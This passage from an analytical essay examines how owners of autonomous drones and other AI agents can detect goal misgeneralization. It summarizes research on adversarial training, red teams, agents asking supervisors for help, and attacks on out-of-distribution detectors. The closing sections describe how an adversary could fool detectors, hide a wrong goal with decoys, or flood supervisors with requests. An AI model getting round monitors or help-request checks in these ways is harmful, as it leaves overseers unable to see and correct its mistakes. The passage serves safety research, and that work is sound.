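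Volume also helps when enemy interference masks a wrong goal, because an army that flies thousands of drones a day accumulates the missions needed to detect it much faster than a small fleet does. The enemy also keeps creating conditions in which the intended and learned goals lead to different behavior, which a taxi might meet once a year. On this view, an armed force that studied its own footage carefully would find a wrong goal long before a civilian operator with the same agent.

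The footage is limited as evidence, however. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to watch 2 million hours, so software has to select what people see, and it can only select for problems that somebody has thought of. Crews earn points for hits, so they have little reason to upload flights on which they found nothing. Most of the footage from those years also shows drones steered by people, whose choices reveal nothing about an agent's goals.

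The supply of video may shrink as drones become more autonomous. A piloted drone transmits video because its pilot needs it, but an autonomous drone may carry no modem, like the later V2Us. Owners would then be unable to watch the drone's learned behaviour as it gains more influence over the mission.

Published update times don't clearly show that systems are updated faster in combat either. Waymo took eight weeks to get from its first known case to a fix in every car, and Pangram took about two months to improve its detection of GPT 5.4 text. The Ukrainian team behind Lima needed three months to respond to one change in Russian antennas. Scaleout promises one-day retraining, but the retraining can start only once somebody knows what to retrain the model on, and finding the cause can take much longer.

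### Where to draw the line

The average number of missions before the owner notices a wrong goal was $1/(\beta p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the owner both sees an incident and blames the learned goal. Splitting $p$ into its two parts separates the effects that "civilian" and "military" mix together. Let $s$ be the chance that the owner learns the mission failed, and $d$ the chance that it then finds the right cause:

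$$\text{missions}=\frac{1}{\beta s d},\qquad \text{incidents}=\frac{1}{s d}$$

Independent observers raise $s$, and recovering the system and its recordings raises $d$. A hostile setting raises $\beta$ but lowers $d$, because the enemy's actions offer other explanations for the system's behavior. The values below are invented.

| System | $\beta$ | $s$ | $d$ | Missions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
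| Taxi, with other people's cameras watching | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Taxi, with no outside cameras | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Interceptor over its owner's territory | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Strike drone that never returns | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The interceptor and the strike drone both face an enemy, but the strike drone's owner needs 80 times as many missions, and suffers 80 times as many failures, before noticing the wrong goal. This is because the interceptor's owner can examine the wreckage, as Ukraine did with Russia's decoys. The interceptor needs a tenth as many missions as the well-observed taxi to reveal the wrong goal, but it has five times as many failures in the process. A taxi without outside cameras takes as long to diagnose as the strike drone, which never comes back, but has a fiftieth as many failures.

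Whether an agent is civilian or military doesn't reliably predict how soon its owner will notice that it has misgeneralized its goal. A supply truck driving itself around a guarded base is more like a self-driving taxi than a strike drone. A company's AI agent that screens messages for fraud is civilian, but it faces people who adapt to it, and its owner seldom learns which frauds it let through. Recovery and independent observers matter most for counting failures. Hostility mainly determines how quickly failures occur and how many other explanations the owner has to rule out.

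An owner has some control over two of the three. It can't make the enemy less hostile, but it can send a second drone to film a sample of missions or put a recorder in an aircraft that is likely to return. If watching every other mission raised $s$ for the strike drone from 0.05 to 0.5, the expected number of failures before the owner noticed would fall from 1,000 to 100. The second drone would need its own operators and a different navigation system, since one false satellite signal could otherwise send both to the same wrong clearing.

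## Training and testing against a simulated adversary

An owner can raise beta without waiting for an enemy, by creating as many distinguishing situations as it likes in a simulator. It knows where the simulated radar stands and can replay every run, so it has a good chance of seeing a failure and finding the cause. But it has to find those situations without knowing which proxy goal it is looking for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a program that plays the enemy during training to search for such situations. They prove that, under ideal conditions, an agent trained this way can lose only a small amount by pursuing a wrong goal.

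### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the best average reward over a fixed mix of training situations, $\Lambda_{\rm train}$. Because training stops within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, it can end at any policy $\pi$ for which

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm train})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm train})-\varepsilon$$

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. It judges a policy by whichever mix of situations gives it the highest average regret, $G^R$, and seeks the policy whose worst case is mildest. Training can then end at any policy for which

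$$\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

Suppose 99 of every 100 radars in a simulator are at the ends of tracks. A drone that always flies to the ends of tracks collects about 99% of the available reward, so ordinary training does little to change it. A simulated adversary that maximizes regret would put every radar in the woods and leave them there until training had changed the drone. If the drone then learned to search only the woods, the adversary would move the radars back to the tracks. The adversary can keep increasing regret by moving the radars until the drone finds them wherever they are.

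### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem is the earlier result that a small alpha leaves room for a wrong goal. In symbols, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, ordinary training can end at a proxy-pursuing policy for which

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm use})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm use})-\beta C$$

The second theorem covers every policy that meets the minimax-regret condition, not just some of them:

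$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm use})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm use})-\varepsilon$$

With the earlier numbers, minimax-regret training cuts the possible loss in deployment from more than 0.45 to at most 0.02. The second bound does not depend on alpha or beta, so an adversary who raises beta from zero to one gains almost nothing.

The simulated adversary could have chosen any mix the agent meets in use, so the agent's regret on that mix can't exceed its worst-case regret. Training has brought the worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, which is zero because a policy that observes the whole situation can act optimally in each one. Conversely, an agent that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best result on every possible mix must satisfy the minimax-regret condition.

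A drone on a real mission can't see the whole situation. From its launch point, it can't tell whether the radar is at the end of a track or among the trees, so wherever it looks first, it will sometimes lose time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, but with a weaker guarantee. Suppose even the best drone loses an average of 0.30 on the hardest mix, while a drone suited to the enemy's actual mix would lose only 0.05 on it. The bound then loosens by the difference, 0.25, and the trained drone may fall up to 0.27 short of the best one for that mix. The paper points to a refined objective that could address this.

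If the simulated adversary is imperfect but always comes within $\eta$ of the worst case, the agent may lose up to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

### Three maze games

The experiments used three computer games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and for comparison also trained with none and with only distinguishing levels. They tested on distinguishing levels.

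| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below those shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, so they had kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

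The researchers compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods. Prioritized level replay trains the agent on a store of 4,096 levels and keeps replacing low-regret levels with newly generated ones on which the agent's regret is higher. ACCEL does the same and also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. So once ACCEL finds a rare distinguishing level, it can fill its store with variations.

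Both methods use the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible score. One version of each method got that score exactly from a program that solves the maze. The other estimated regret as the highest score the agent had ever reached on that level minus its recent average.

In Cheese in the Corner, every adversarial version learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three games at every share above zero. The published training settings imply that, at the lowest of those shares, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million levels generated in each cheese game were distinguishing.

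ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. Where chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so its best score so far is well below the highest possible score and the estimated regret is too low. The adversary therefore discarded the levels the agent most needed to train on.

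Longer training helped ordinary agents only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when one training level in 1,000 distinguished the cheese from the dish, they gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million. The proxy's prominence also mattered. The dish took up six layers of the agent's input and the cheese took up one. When the dish also took up one, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares.

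Even with the adversarial methods, some agents had blind spots. When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, these agents failed to collect it from some positions, which an enemy could exploit.

### What the simulator has to contain

The theorem covers only situations that the simulated adversary can create. When there were no distinguishing training levels, prioritized level replay failed because it had none to replay. Standard ACCEL also failed, because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. A variant whose edits could put the cheese anywhere still prevented misgeneralization.

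The designers of that variant had to let the cheese move, but they didn't have to know that the agent would learn "go to the corner". Likewise, the drone's owner could let the simulator place each object independently of the others, without suspecting tracks in particular. In another experiment, the cheese appeared only in a region around the corner during training and anywhere in the maze during testing. Adversarial training sometimes still produced the intended goal, while ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. So a simulator may not need to include the enemy's exact move if it includes a mild version.

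A simulator that rearranges known objects won't produce one that nobody has modelled. A simulator built before July 2024 would have included a decoy like the Gerbera only if somebody had thought of it. Simulators also can't reproduce measures the enemy is holding in reserve, for the same reason that exercises can't.

The method also assumes that the reward stays correct in distinguishing situations. This is easy to ensure for the reconnaissance drone, because the simulator can check whether a photograph contains the radar. It is harder for an air-defence agent facing a Gerbera that might be empty or carry listening equipment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. An error there would probably do more harm than it would in ordinary training, because the adversary concentrates training on those cases.

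### Red teams that choose their own tactics

A red team that chooses its own tactics instead of following a script can try things that no simulator designer included. Simulation can measure part of the value of this freedom. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained a simulated attacker against a team of four defenders on a board of 10 lanes. The attacker spends a limited supply of energy on units, choosing each one's lane, speed, health, range and other traits. The units then advance by a fixed rule, so the attacker's tactics are limited to what it sends, where and when. The defenders lose if a unit gets past them or any defender dies.

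| Who learned, over 500 games | Average length of a game | Games with attacks on both flanks | Games in which defenders spread out to cover several threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 83 steps | 94% | 93% |
| Neither side (random play) | 19 steps | 10% | 1% |
| Only the defenders | 216 steps | not applicable | 13% |
| Only the attacker | 14 steps | 14% | not applicable |

In Hill's study, the defenders trained against a random attacker survived longest but learned almost no teamwork. An owner who judged them by survival alone would have preferred them, although they had never faced an adaptive opponent. Hill didn't study proxy goals. The attacker could also only choose from a menu of unit traits, whereas the Marines who hid from a detector under a cardboard box weren't limited to set options.

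A red team also needs the right definition of success. Rewarding it for every agent failure gives it a reason to set impossible tasks, such as a radar locked in a concrete garage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the equivalent by having their adversaries minimize the agent's reward instead of maximizing its regret. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

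An owner could avoid this by crediting the red team only for missions where the drone fails but another searcher, such as a human pilot flying a similar aircraft, succeeds. The pilot's result serves as an estimate of the best possible result. This has the same weakness as the estimate in Keys and Chests. If the pilot also misses a well-hidden radar, the red team gets no credit for what may be its most valuable find.

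Once a red team finds a proxy goal, retraining the agent on the team's scenarios may not remove it. Brown and Young found that the order of training matters. When the goals of two training stages shared a feature, such as a colour, agents came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the stages could change an agent's final preferences significantly. A drone retrained on scenes that still contain many radars at the ends of tracks might therefore still favour tracks and learn little about woods. This extrapolates from coloured shapes in small mazes, but it is a reason to repeat the red team's test with new layouts after retraining. New attacks also kept beating retrained versions of KataGo.

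### Agents that ask for help

If the simulator and the red team both miss a situation, the agent will first meet it in use, where it could stop and ask a supervisor. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on an agent trained in CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. The supervisor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, that chose the action whenever the first agent asked. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

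In the first test, the agent asked for help whenever its network was unsure which action to take. Five measures of uncertainty worked about equally well, and with all of them the agent collected the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only real difference from training.

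The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what training data look like and flags anything far from them. It did better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image, but barely better when applied to the image itself. Asking the supervisor for help at random moments clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly matched the detector. Random requests probably came earlier in the level, while the supervisor could still steer the agent to the coin.

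To find out why the detectors failed, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to request help, which no owner could do in advance. The program that received the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other, which received only the agent's internal representation, requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's network apparently doesn't represent the coin, because training never required it to. Methods that rely on the network's uncertainty can't react to information the network has discarded.

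A drone with the track-end proxy could likewise fly confidently past a radar in the woods and ask for help only at the empty clearing. The request would come too late to save the mission, but it could help the owner notice the wrong goal by flagging the mission for investigation.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot arms. It compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more elaborate methods in several. In 10 of the 19, simple confidence scores did significantly better than the anomaly detector, the reverse of the CoinRun result. Also in 10 of the 19, the methods fell well short of a policy trained on the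 test conditions themselves. The paper's procedure for tuning a method before deployment requires a rough estimate of how badly the unaided agent will do once deployed. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, but in war the enemy largely determines how badly the agent does.

Theory limits what any such method can guarantee. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so 99.9% safety per step gives only about a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent either asks a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable from feedback in the standard setting, both the rate of questions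 and the regret approach zero over a long enough period.

A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act alone when its current state is close to one it has already asked about, and ask for help otherwise. The theory allows an adversary to generate the environment. But the rule is safe only if states that are close by the agent's measure call for similar actions, and an enemy would look for close states that call for different ones.

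### Making the unfamiliar look familiar

An adversary who wants to stop an agent from asking for help in a new situation has to make that situation resemble an old one. Much research on this concerns detectors, programs that decide whether an image resembles their training data. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that small, targeted changes to an image's pixels easily made even the strongest detectors mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones, or the reverse. Combining several detectors helped. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested ten strong detectors against unfamiliar images designed to fool them. All ten did notably worse in more than one kind of test, and some accepted any image of a certain colour. Improving a detector against one kind of attack didn't necessarily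 help against another.

Protecting out-of-distribution detectors from attack remains an open problem. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that attacks still make these detectors fail, even though their alarms are meant to prompt a human check. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tries to counter the attacks by scoring 25 noisy copies of each image and favouring stable scores. Its tests let the attacker see the detector's internals, which an enemy could do only after capturing a drone or obtaining its software. The attacks also alter digital images, and painting the same changes on a vehicle is harder, as the weak results for printed roof decals suggest.

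The enemy may not need any of this. The track, the clearing and the trees are all familiar to the drone, and only the radar's position is new. The drone is likely to send a request only when it reaches an empty clearing, so the enemy could park a plywood radar there. The drone would photograph it and fly home without sending a request, and the mission would look successful to the owner. Once the enemy has worked out what the drone flies toward, a decoy could hide the wrong goal until someone examines the photographs closely.

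An adversary can also do the opposite and make familiar scenes look strange, so that every drone sends its supervisor a request at once. If a supervisor can answer 30 requests an hour and the adversary triggers 90, two thirds go unanswered, and the owner may turn the feature off.

The enemy can't prevent random requests by changing how anything looks, an advantage that the CoinRun experiments didn't measure. Suppose the drone has a 5% chance of sending its supervisor a picture at each moment, and the radar in the woods is in view for 30 moments. The chance that the supervisor receives at least one picture with the radar in it is $1-0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. The supervisor would still have to recognize the radar among the trees, and the drone would need a working link, which the enemy can jam or use to locate the drone. A drone that stores the pictures until it returns doesn't need the link,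 but its owner learns of the mistake only after the mission, and only if the drone comes back.
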